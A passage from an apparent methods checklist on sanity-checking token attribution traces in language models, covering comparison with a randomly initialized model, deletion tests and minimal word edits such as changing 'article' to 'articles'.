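5. Compute the trace for the same inputs with a randomly initialized copy of the model. If the two traces rank the tokens almost identically, the pattern probably comes from the architecture or the input and not from what the model learned. A difference alone isn't enough, as the tabular models of Biccari and colleagues showed, so also delete tokens from the *trained* model's input in the order given by the untrained trace. The trained trace should do clearly better.
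6. For an important individual case, edit the highest-scoring word in a way that keeps the text natural, such as changing "article" to "articles" in the verb-number task. Make a similar edit to a low-scoring word. If only the first edit changes the prediction, the trace has identified a word that matters for that input.
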